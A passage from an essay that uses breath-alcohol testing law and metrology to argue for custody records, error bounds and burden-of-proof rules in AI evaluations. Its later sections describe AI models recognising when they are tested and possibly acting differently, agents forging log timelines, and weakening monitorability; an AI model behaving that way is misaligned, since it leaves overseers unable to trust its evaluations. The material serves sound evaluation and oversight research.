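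The firm's argument is weak, because a better procedure does not show that an earlier reading was wrong. Accepting it would also penalise any laboratory that improved a procedure after a mistake. Ramsay's complaint about the missing data is much stronger. The Bureau's conclusion is probably right for most of the tests, because a typing error changes neither the gas nor the driver's breath. But the recalculation depends on knowing which cylinder was in each machine, and wrong serial numbers make that less certain. For each test, the Bureau could publish the cylinder's certificate, the evidence that this cylinder was installed, the typed value and the control reading, so that anyone could repeat the subtraction.

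Aitkin County dismissed charges against at least one driver, and Ramsay said that prosecutors would not revive dismissed cases. Minnesota had the readings it needed to check its results, unlike New Jersey in *Cassidy*, but it worked out what they meant too late for some prosecutions.

No appellate court appears to have ruled on the wrong cylinder values. Minnesota's rules generally favour admitting breath tests. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Admission into Evidence of Results of Approved Breath Tests*, a result from a fully trained operator needs no prior expert testimony that the type of instrument is trustworthy. In May 2025 the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2025) reversed a judge who had rejected driver Derek Knapp's reading. The state had shown that a certified operator ran the test and that the instrument passed its diagnostic checks, and Knapp had produced no evidence that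 the result was unreliable. A driver whose control test used a wrong cylinder value would have a better argument, because the error affects one of the checks the state relies on.

Knapp's own challenge concerned the 15-minute observation period, and the Minnesota Supreme Court's *En Banc Calendar* (2026) listed his appeal for 5 January 2026. The journalist Bill Keller (2026) reported in *Minnesota Supreme Court clarifies rules on breathalyzer test results* that the court issued a ruling on 12 November that will change how judges decide whether breath tests are admissible. That ruling may be the decision in Knapp's case. Either way, the Court of Appeals' approach may no longer be good law.

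### Why police need not keep the breath

Minnesota's scientists could recalculate the control tests but could not retest any driver's breath, because the instrument had expelled it. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), drivers with readings above the limit argued that the police should have saved breath samples for them. The technology to do so existed, and a California appeals court agreed with the drivers.

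The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Marshall wrote that the constitutional duty to preserve evidence covers only evidence whose value to the defence was apparent before it was destroyed and which the defendant could not replace by other reasonable means. A breath sample met neither condition. The instrument was accurate enough that a saved sample would rarely help a driver. Drivers could also challenge a reading by inspecting the machine and its weekly calibration results and by questioning the officer who ran the test. Four years later, in *Arizona v. Youngblood*, the Court added that losing evidence that might have helped a defendant violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith.

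*Trombetta* makes the maintenance file more important, because calibration results take the place of the missing sample. A driver who cannot get those results has little left to examine, so it mattered that the Massachusetts breath-testing office withheld records of failed calibrations.

The reasoning in *Trombetta* does little to justify AI developers discarding records. A transcript of a model's messages, commands and outputs remains after the run ends, and storing it usually costs far less than producing it. Chen and Liu used such records to correct published scores without rerunning any models. No one can tell in advance which transcripts will matter, so a rule that preserved only evidence of apparent value would lose the ones that reveal an unexpected fault. Dangerous methods or personal data in a transcript are a reason to restrict access to it rather than delete it.

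### How much of a score the records support

Keeping a transcript is not always enough. If a model reports that it has changed a setting on a phone, only the phone's final state shows whether it did. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, measured how often this problem arises on five benchmarks. For each task they wrote a checklist based on the benchmark's own definition of success, then compared it with the stored files. They labelled a run a pass if the files supported success, a fail if the files contradicted it, and unknown if the files could not settle the matter. This gives two bounds:

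lowest possible score = passes / all runs

highest possible score = (passes + unknowns) / all runs

| Benchmark | Reported score | Bounds from stored evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (tasks and security attacks) | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (app tasks) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
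| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

The AndroidWorld score could be nearly right or about four times too high, because half of the runs lacked the final state needed to check them. Better storage would help with this. The retail benchmark's records are almost complete, but its reported score is 6 points above the highest score consistent with them. Its grader must have passed some failed attempts, so a better grader would help there.

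AppWorld does well here even though Chen could not test its grader from outside. An auditor may be able to verify stored outcomes but not run new attempts through the grader, and a custody record should allow both.

Bounds also show differences that a score alone does not. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a benchmark of how well online shops work for AI shopping agents. Two shops each scored 50. At one, an anti-bot barrier limited the agent to 15 per cent of the evidence, and the bounds were 7.5 to 92.5. At the other, the agent could see 90 per cent, and the bounds were 45 to 55.

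A checker with no "unknown" category can record missing evidence as failure. Ruiqi Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, hid essential fields in copies of 192 customer service records, nearly all of which showed a successful return of goods. An ordinary checker marked all 192 copies as failures. A version that first checked whether the evidence was complete marked them all as unknown. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the ordinary checker's error would have made a capable model look safe.

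These bounds describe runs that have already taken place. They are not confidence intervals and don't indicate how a new set of runs would turn out. A narrow bound also doesn't show how the model succeeded. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) points out that a benchmark can confirm an outcome without showing whether information the model found along the way supported it. A model that finds the answer online may leave the same final state as one that works it out.

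### A custody record for an AI evaluation

The record proposed below is inferred from breath-test files and from faults that auditors have found in harnesses. Parts of it match *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which recommends pinning and disclosing software versions and releasing the actions, screenshots, tool outputs, timestamps and state changes behind each score.

| Item | What to keep | Problem it can expose |
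|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A fingerprint of the weights; for a hosted model, the name requested, the name returned and the date | Another version took the test |
| Harness, scaffold and grader | Exact versions and fingerprints | Different graders produced scores that a chart compares |
| Task set | A fingerprint of every task and answer | Somebody edited or removed a task |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, budgets, hardware and host | Poor conditions held the model back |
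| Attempts | Full transcripts and final states, with each action labelled by its source | The grader gave a wrong verdict, or added its own steps to the log |
| Exclusions and reruns | Every dropped or repeated attempt, with the reason, the time and the person responsible | The team kept only the convenient results |
| Access | Who could change the files, and each change they made | Somebody altered the record later |

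Excluded runs need as much care as the transcripts. A team that reruns a test only when it dislikes the result will bias the score even if every log is genuine. Numbering each run in an outside register before it starts would help, because an abandoned run would then leave a gap in the sequence.

The harness, not the model, should write the log. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) warns of "timeline forgery", in which an agent gets an unexpected result and then claims to have predicted it. Software can add entries to an append-only log but can't change old ones, so the log preserves what the agent wrote before the result.

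A harness can also record results incorrectly. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a mismatch between two parts of their own harness that recorded every script failure as a success. Their ordinary software tests missed it, and they found it only by searching the database. A log of verdicts alone would have preserved the error, which is a good reason to store the raw output too. They also had to revise the format of their results 13 times in five weeks, usually because a later analysis needed information they had not saved.

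Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring records on whether they hold enough evidence to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim, including what the agent had permission to do and what a safety monitor could see. Four sets of existing records scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1. None met the conditions for replaying a decision with, for example, different permissions. This was a small demonstration, and the scores measure how complete a record is, not whether it is true.

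### What a hash or a signature can prove

The digital fingerprints in the table are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a good modern function. A reviewer can therefore check secret tasks against a fingerprint published before the run.

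Engineers can also link the entries in a log:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

Here H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering the tenth entry changes every later hash. But someone who controls the whole log could rewrite it from the tenth entry onwards and recompute the chain, or cut off the end. To prevent this, the developer can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

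To sign a log digitally, the signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the contents are true. In New Jersey, a coordinator allegedly signed certificates for checks he had skipped.

An intact file can also be attached to the wrong result. Ruiqi Gao made 48 altered versions of evaluation records, with faults such as a changed task specification or random seed. A check that used only hashes accepted 36 of them, because each file was undamaged even though it no longer belonged to that assessment. A fuller check, which also compared the identities of the run, task and grader, rejected all 48. A record should therefore bind its parts together as well as hash each one. Gao chose the faults, so these figures do not measure how often such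 mix-ups happen in practice.

Hardware attestation can show whether the named software actually ran. Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes it and uses the key to sign the hash together with a fresh number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If that program also hashes the model's weights before loading them, an outsider can confirm that a particular harness tested a particular model, without seeing the code or the weights.

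Attestation cannot show that the program is free of bugs, that the tasks measure anything useful or that the developer disclosed every run. The Minnesota instruments would have passed, since they ran the correct software with a wrong number. Attestation also depends on the hardware's key staying secret. In 2025 academic researchers extracted such keys from server processors by connecting inexpensive equipment to the memory. The attack required physical access to the machine, which is a serious limitation of attestation because the developer being checked often has that access. Running the evaluation on an outside evaluator's hardware would give stronger evidence.

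### Is the tested model the released model?

A breath sample needs almost no chain of custody, because it passes from the driver to the instrument in seconds. A model is more like a vial of blood that leaves the room before analysis. Developers often test several versions during training, then adjust the model, compress its weights or change its instructions before release.

Comparing hashes of the weights shows whether two models are identical, but not how much they differ. Compressing the weights changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost the same. The developer would then need a bridging test, in which both versions attempt the same tasks, to show that the old results still apply.

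Some differences between the tested and released models are deliberate. For example, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using versions that almost never refuse. The custody record should name the model the test version was made from and list what the developer changed. Otherwise a reader could not tell whether a low score reflects the released model's limits or damage from the extra training. Tests of safeguards, however, need the released product itself, because they test its filters and instructions.

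Users of a hosted model cannot hash its weights. They see a name, which the provider may point to a new version. Ruiqi Gao's records include both the name requested and the name the provider returned, which would reveal a substitution only if the provider labelled it. Repeating a fixed set of prompts might reveal a large change, though normal variation between answers could hide a small one. Attestation of the released service would be better evidence, if providers offered it.

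### When a new test is due

A breath result does not expire. If a driver's breath alcohol was 0.09 at 11 p.m. on a Friday, that is still true a year later. The instrument's calibration does expire, but that affects only later tests. An AI score can go out of date because people use it to judge what a model can do months after the test.

Gilda and Gilda propose an expiry date for every score. Ratings from crowd workers might last for weeks, a controlled study for months and a mathematical proof indefinitely. After that date, users should treat the result as "uncertain, not disproved". The lengths are suggestions, and Gilda and Gilda leave testing them to future work.

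Their argument relies partly on evidence that fixed benchmarks leak into training data within months. A leak makes a benchmark less useful for newer models, but the score of a model trained before the leak can stand. A better scaffold, by contrast, can make an old score too low even though the model has not changed. Specific events therefore seem a better guide than a date alone to how long a result stays good. The triggers below are proposals.

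| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further or changes its weights | Run a bridging test, then a full test if the results differ |
| The released product gains new tools or loses a safeguard | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |
| Somebody corrects the grader | Regrade the stored attempts and list every changed verdict |
| A known-answer check fails | Stop relying on scores since the last good check until someone has reviewed them |
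| The tasks or answers become public | Use new tasks for models trained afterwards |
| Somebody finds a better way to draw out the capability | Test the existing model again with that method |
| The model does something in use that its score suggested it could not | Suspend reliance on the score and investigate |

A withdrawn score should stay in the record. Ruiqi Gao's system keeps the original verdict readable but stops people from using it in a current report once its supporting evidence no longer matches. Minnesota similarly promised to send amended results to the police, prosecutors and defence lawyers in each case.

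A date is still useful as a backstop, because people may miss a trigger. Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, could serve as this backstop if each one listed the scores it still relied on and the events since each test. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that teams might rerun a benchmark just to make a score look fresh. Rerunning leaked tasks would reset the date without improving the evidence, so the record should give the reason for each new test.

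The main objection to triggers is that a developer may change a model every week, while a full set of safety tests can take much longer. A short bridging test would let the developer check most updates quickly, but it could miss a change in a capability it does not cover. Several small updates could also add up to a large one, so the developer should compare each version with the last fully tested model rather than last week's.

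## Measurement error near a limit

Good records can show that an instrument was sound, but a driver who blew into it ten times would still get several slightly different readings. According to Jones and Cowan, the blood alcohol of arrested drivers averages between 0.15 and 0.18 in most countries. These differences hardly matter at that level, but they can decide a case at 0.083.

### Bias and random error

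Rod Gullberg developed Washington State's method for calculating the uncertainty of a breath test. Gullberg, in *Measurement Uncertainty in Forensic Toxicology*, writes a result as a sum:

measured value = true value + bias + random error

Calibration can correct bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Random error varies from breath to breath, so calibration cannot correct it, but averaging two breaths reduces it by about 30 per cent.

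Three judges found in King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* (2010) that Washington's DataMaster instruments could read up to 5 per cent high or low and stay in service, and that their printouts did not correct for this. Suppose an instrument reads 5 per cent high and gives results of 0.082 and 0.084. The corrected average is 0.083 / 1.05, or 0.079, so the best estimate of the driver's alcohol level is under the 0.08 limit even though both printed results are over it.

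Errors from separate sources partly cancel, so adding them directly would overstate the total. An analyst expresses each one as a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation it would cause in the result. If the sources are independent, they combine like this:

combined uncertainty = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

Uncertainties of 3 and 4 therefore combine to 5, and the largest source dominates. Metrologists call an itemised list of these sources an uncertainty budget. Gullberg works one out for a driver whose two results, 0.081 and 0.085, average 0.0824 after correction for bias. The sizes below follow from his figures.

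| Source of error | Standard uncertainty (g per 210 litres) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between breaths, averaged over two | 0.0022 | 84% |
| Conversion from the simulator's solution to its vapour | 0.0008 | 11% |
| The instrument's readings of the control sample | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Purchased reference standard | 0.0003 | 1% |
| Laboratory analysis of the solution and controls | 0.0002 | 1% |
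| Combined | 0.0024 | 100% |

Gullberg estimated the first row from almost 28,000 pairs of breath tests. That row covers the driver's breathing as well as the instrument's variation, so a purer reference standard would barely improve the result. The budget leaves out differences in people's blood-to-breath ratios because it concerns breath alcohol. The Washington State Patrol includes much the same sources of error in its own calculation.

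Calibration can add more uncertainty than it does here. The Alaska Department of Public Safety states an uncertainty of 0.004 for its calibrations near the limit, which is two standard uncertainties, so one is 0.002. Combining 0.002 with Gullberg's 0.0022 for the two breaths gives about 0.003. This mixes figures from two states and may count some instrument variation twice, but 0.003 seems a reasonable round number.

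An uncertainty budget includes only the errors that someone thought to enter. Writers in LCGC, a chromatography magazine, criticized a forensic laboratory system that put the uncertainty of its blood-alcohol tests at 4.3 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the variability it counted came from repeat analysis of pure standards, although the test was meant for blood. Breath testing has a similar gap. The AAFS Standards Board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 056* (2025), an American forensic standard, covers the calibration of breath instruments. An earlier proposal on the same subject, OSAC's *Standard Practices for Evaluating Measurement Uncertainty of Quantitative Measurements in Forensic Toxicology*, explicitly excluded the breath tests themselves, where Gullberg found most of the uncertainty.

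Wallace (2010), in *Proficiency Testing as a Basis for Estimating Uncertainty of Measurement*, estimates measurement uncertainty from proficiency tests, in which laboratories measure samples sent by an outside body. These tests can reveal errors that a laboratory would miss when checking its own work. AI evaluators could similarly have several teams test the same model separately.

### How far over the limit is enough

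Take a driver with an average of 0.083, already corrected for bias, and a standard uncertainty of 0.003. The prosecutor needs to rule out only the values below the limit, so the calculation is one-sided. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound is 1.645 standard uncertainties below the reading:

0.083 − 1.645 × 0.003 = 0.078

The bound is below 0.080, so the reading does not show at that confidence that the driver was over the limit. The reading would have to be about 0.085 (0.080 + 1.645 × 0.003) to show that, or 0.087 at 99 per cent confidence.

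A reading of 0.083 is still evidence that the driver's true level is above 0.080. If every nearby level was equally likely before the test, the chance of this is 84 per cent. Gullberg's example gives the same figure, and he leaves the court to decide whether it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. An 84 per cent chance easily meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", which states generally apply when they suspend a licence.

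The reading needed to show that a driver is over the limit depends on the measurement uncertainty. In one example before the King County judges, the average reading was 0.085, with a 99 per cent interval from 0.0733 to 0.0961. This implies a standard uncertainty of about 0.0044, so a reading on that instrument would have to be about 0.087 to show with 95 per cent confidence that the driver was over the limit.

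### What jurisdictions allow for error

Some jurisdictions ignore the error. By statute in Alaska, the working tolerance of an approved, properly calibrated instrument does not affect the result. Iowa subtracts the established margin of error from the result before deciding whether to revoke a licence.

Dropping the third decimal of a reading gives the driver no allowance for measurement error where the offence begins at 0.08. A reading of 0.080 still counts, and 0.079 would be below the limit even if the third decimal were kept. The practice only prevents 0.079 from being rounded up to 0.08.

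Jones and Cowan describe stronger safeguards, including reporting the lower result, subtracting 0.015 from the average, and prosecuting only above 0.09 or 0.10 where the limit is 0.08. The table shows the estimated effects of these safeguards, based on the variation between breaths in Gullberg's data and the assumption that the instrument has no bias.

| Practice | Driver truly at 0.078 counts as over | Driver truly at 0.090 escapes |
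|---|---|---|
| Use the average, with or without the third decimal | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| Use the lower of two breaths | 6% | 0.2% |
| Prosecute only above 0.090 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| Subtract 0.015 from the average | Under 0.1% | 98% |

Using the lower of the two breath readings looks like the best compromise, but it gives little protection against a bias that raises both readings. If the instrument reads 5 per cent high, the driver at 0.078 counts as over the limit in slightly more than half of tests.

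For blood samples, laboratories in England and Wales subtract 6 milligrams per 100 millilitres from the measured level, or 6 per cent if that is more, and report that the level is "not less than" the remainder, according to *Development of a Gas-Tight Syringe Headspace GC-FID Method*. A sample that measures 84 is therefore reported as not less than 78, which is under the limit of 80. The allowance is about twice the uncertainty that the article gives for its own method at that level, even at 99.7 per cent confidence. With the "not less than" wording, a court can see what the measurement supports without doing any statistics.

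### The King County ruling

In August 2010 the King County judges heard five days of testimony on whether prosecutors could present a breath reading without its uncertainty. The state laboratory had adopted Gullberg's method the year before but calculated an interval only on request. It had done about 650 calculations, while police had run at least 25,000 tests. The laboratory's procedures included no notice to drivers that they could request one.

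The state argued that neither the statute nor the laboratory's protocols required an interval. The judges praised the laboratory's work but found a reading without an interval "inherently misleading", because jurors tend to treat a machine's number as exact. Even the laboratory's three top officials could not determine a driver's true level without calculating the interval. The dispute in *Keller*, which the Washington Supreme Court later settled, concerned the fourth decimal place, but the measurement uncertainty here affected the third and sometimes the second.

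In September the judges ordered prosecutors to give every defendant the interval, and ruled that if the defence objected, they would exclude a reading unless prosecutors supplied one. This required little extra work, since the laboratory could produce a table for each instrument at its annual check. But the judges relied partly on Washington's ability to measure uncertainty, which they believed no other breath-test programme in the country did. That part of their reasoning would not apply to a laboratory that had never calculated an interval. A rule for AI evaluations should therefore require an error estimate from every developer, not only from those that already calculate one.

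The judges knew of only two other state courts that had considered the question. In 1978 Nebraska's highest court held that a test must show the prohibited level "outside of any error or tolerance inherent in the testing process". Two years later a Hawaii appeals court ruled on two drivers' readings of 0.10 and 0.11. The legal presumption began at 0.10, but the margin of error could put both drivers below that level, so the court held that the trial judge had to disregard the presumption. Both decisions concerned whether a reading was enough to convict, while the King County order concerned whether a jury could hear it.

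The order stood until 2013, when the Washington Court of Appeals held that a reading is admissible without an interval and that the defence can raise the uncertainty at trial. The ruling fits the state's general approach of leaving such complaints to the jury, but the chance to raise uncertainty helps only drivers whose lawyers know to ask about it.

### A model near a 20 per cent limit

Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if it would succeed at fewer than 20 per cent of a certain class of dangerous tasks. The model passes 36 of 200 independent tasks, or 18 per cent. The standard error, which plays the role of the standard uncertainty, is:

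√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The developer has to rule out values above the limit, so it adds the margin instead of subtracting it. The upper bound is 18 + 1.645 × 2.7, or about 22.5 per cent, so the test has not shown that the model is under 20 per cent. The bound would stay below the limit only with 31 or fewer successes. These figures use the normal approximation. An exact binomial calculation gives a bound of about 23 per cent and allows at most 30 successes, so the developer should choose the method before it sees the score.

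Bias in the grader also shifts the estimate. If known-answer checks show that the grader fails one correct attempt in ten, the 36 passes represent about 40 real successes. The best estimate of the success rate is then 20 per cent, before the developer adds any margin.

The calculation also assumes that each task gives separate information. Test writers often produce several versions of one problem, and a model that solves one version will probably solve the others. Suppose the 200 tasks form 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family. The variance grows by this factor:

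1 + (tasks per family − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 200 tasks then give about as much information as 54 independent ones. The upper bound for a score of 18 per cent rises to 26.6 per cent, and the bound would stay under 20 per cent only with 25 or fewer successes. With just 20 families, these figures are rough estimates.

### Sixty thousand agent runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score changes when the same agent repeats a benchmark. They tested 12 configurations, combining three open models, two scaffolds and two settings for randomness. Each attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

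Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and somebody who ran the benchmark once could have reported any score between them. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. They are a better guide to how much scores vary, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more runs.

Runs still diverged with the randomness set to zero, typically within the first 1 per cent of the transcript. In theory, a model at this setting always chooses the most likely next token and repeats itself exactly, but small numerical differences in the computing can change a choice. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, until one proposed to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" it. The first run looked in a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

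Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting one of 1 point takes 36. These figures allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 20 per cent chance of missing the improvement. The models were much weaker than today's best and the tasks came from one benchmark, so other evaluations may need more or fewer runs.

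An older paper, *SWE-agent* (2024), reported six runs of GPT-4 on a smaller, 300-task version of the benchmark. The scores ranged from 17.3 to 18.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. They were probably this close partly by luck, because results on individual tasks changed considerably between runs. With two attempts per task, the share solved at least once was 6 points higher than with one. That much change implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in the total score.

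More runs would not have removed the 6-point effect of memory settings that Anthropic found, because that effect is a bias.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

Whether repeated runs can clear the model in the example depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

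Extra runs measure more precisely how a model does on the tasks in the test but give no information about tasks left out. In the example, suppose half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs of the same task. That split is realistic, since one agent in the Bjarnason study averaged 34.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies that about half of its variation came from differences between runs of the same task. Suppose also that the model now attempts all 200 tasks five times and again averages 18 per cent.

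| Test and claim | Standard error (points) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 200 independent tasks, claim about similar tasks | 2.7 | 22.5% |
| One run of 20 families of ten tasks, claim about similar tasks | 5.2 | 26.6% |
| Five runs of 200 independent tasks, claim about similar tasks | 2.1 | 21.5% |
| The same five runs, claim about these 200 tasks only | 0.9 | 19.4% |

The last two rows use the same results, but the model passes only under the narrower claim. A release decision needs the broader claim, because an attacker is not limited to the evaluator's 200 tasks. Even unlimited runs of those tasks would only lower the broader claim's bound to about 21.2 per cent. A developer who treated the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 independent tasks would get a bound just under 20 per cent and wrongly conclude that the model had passed.

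NIST tested 22 leading models on three question-and-answer benchmarks and compared ways of estimating the two quantities. One was a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability together with each question's difficulty. In its simplest form:

log[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so it can estimate performance on questions outside the test.

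According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the methods gave similar scores but different margins of error. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gave too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test. It was valid for generalized accuracy, which is estimated accuracy on similar questions, but running each question several times narrowed the margin, and the mixed model often narrowed it further. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

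The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The AI models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the table questions produced more consistent answers across runs of the same question but more variation in performance between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table set and repeat runs on the fallacy set.

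The method is more precise only if its assumptions hold. If the people who wrote the test included only attacks they knew how to grade, the questions are not a random sample of what an attacker might try, and a narrow margin of error would be falsely reassuring.

### Which way the burden points

A prosecutor has to show that a driver was over the limit, so the lower bound of the error interval must be above it. A developer who wants to release a model should have to show that the model is under the limit, which requires the upper bound to be below it. The choice of burden changes the outcome for every score whose interval includes the limit. The table applies both burdens to one run of the 200 independent tasks.

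| Successes | What the test shows at 95% confidence | With a prosecutor's burden | With a safety burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 or fewer | The model is under 20% | Release | Release |
| 32 to 50 | Neither | Release | Hold |
| 51 or more | The model is over 20% | Hold | Hold |

With a prosecutor's burden, the developer would release a model that had succeeded at a quarter of the dangerous tasks.

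Criminal law accepts that some guilty drivers will escape because the state does a serious wrong when it punishes an innocent person. A model has no similar presumption of innocence, and the people whom a dangerous release would harm have usually had no say in it. This justifies reversing the burden, but it does not settle how strict the gate should be. If a wrongful release would cause harm H and a wrongful delay would cost D, the developer should hold the model when:

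chance that the model is over the limit > D / (D + H)

If a wrongful release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the developer should hold a model when its chance of being over the limit is above 5 per cent. If a wrongful release is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent. The model with 36 successes has about a 23 per cent chance of being over the limit, if every nearby rate was equally likely beforehand, so the developer should hold it under the 5 per cent threshold and release it under the 33 per cent one. A ratio of 19 or higher seems right for a capability that could help someone kill thousands of people, but it would be excessive for one that mainly produces spam.

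An overcautious gate can stop models that are under the limit. With a cut-off of 31 successes, a model whose true rate is 18 per cent would fail about 80 per cent of the time, and one at 15 per cent nearly 40 per cent of the time. Doctors, programmers and the security teams that use models to find flaws before attackers do would have to wait for a better tool. Customers might move to a competitor with a weaker gate. Staff who repeatedly see the gate stop harmless models may also start to treat its warnings as a formality, even when a model is dangerous.

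More independent tasks would reduce these problems without lowering the standard. With 1,000 tasks, a score of 18 per cent would just pass. The developer can also match its response to the strength of the evidence, as states do when they suspend a licence on weaker proof than a conviction requires. For a score between 32 and 50, it could limit access to vetted users while it runs a larger test. It should fix that test's size in advance, because a developer that keeps adding tasks until the bound falls below 20 per cent will clear dangerous models more often than the stated 5 per cent.

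## Test subjects that recognise or alter the test

A margin of error covers chance variation and known faults, but not deliberate attempts to change the result. Some drivers try to change their results, and an AI model can change a result just by behaving differently once it recognises a test.

### What drivers try

Drivers can change their breathing, blow weakly or put something in their mouths. In Jones's 1982 experiment, rapid breathing lowered readings by about 11 per cent. A reduction of that size would bring a driver under 0.080 only if their normal reading was below 0.090. A driver at 0.15, a typical level among people under arrest, would still read about 0.13.

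Holding the breath raised readings in the same experiment, which works against the driver. *Standardised exhaled breath collection for the measurement of exhaled volatile organic compounds* reports no change in ethanol after a 20-second hold, but the ethanol levels in that study were about a thousandth of the American limit, so the result is weak evidence about drivers.

Shallow breaths and sampling too early in the breath also give low readings, according to the review *Biomolecules and Biomarkers Used in Diagnosis of Alcohol Drinking*. A driver could therefore lower the reading by blowing weakly, but the instrument would probably reject the sample, and repeatedly failing to give an acceptable one can lead to a charge of refusing the test.

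The instrument measures alcohol, not the smell of drink, which a mint may hide. Putting something in the mouth mainly delays the test, because the officer has to restart the observation period. *Va. Police* (2026), a news report from September, says police in Charlottesville, Virginia, allege that a woman accused of drink-driving and of crashing into a patrol car drank toilet water in custody to sabotage her breath test, and that officers had to restart the observation. If the allegation is true, she probably gained very little. A reading typically falls by about 0.015 an hour as the body eliminates alcohol, so an extra twenty minutes would lower it by about 0.005. The delay could also raise the reading of someone still absorbing alcohol.

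Knowing about the test does not change the alcohol in a driver's blood. To change the reading, the driver has to alter the breath or the timing, and an officer or a sensor can watch for that. Many AI evaluations measure behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users, which may change when the model detects signs of a test. The Volkswagen software that came up in the Irish case is a closer comparison, because it made the cars run cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

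### How often models suspect a test

On 2 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published findings from its tests of unreleased models. In 96 per cent of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

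AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) places such results within a wider study of how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving system. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or acted on that conclusion. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 also considered that possibility in 90 per cent of real sessions, this would hardly distinguish tests from real work, and a model that acted on it would behave much the same in both. If the rate in real sessions were 5 per cent, there would be much more reason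 to worry.

Anthropic used a narrower measure in its own audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

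The AISI and Anthropic figures can both be right, because they come from different tests and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But the 43 per cent figure depends on a judge's interpretation of internal signals. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Counting a model's remarks about tests is even less reliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more frequent refusals and to new ways of phrasing them. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

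### Whether recognition changes behaviour

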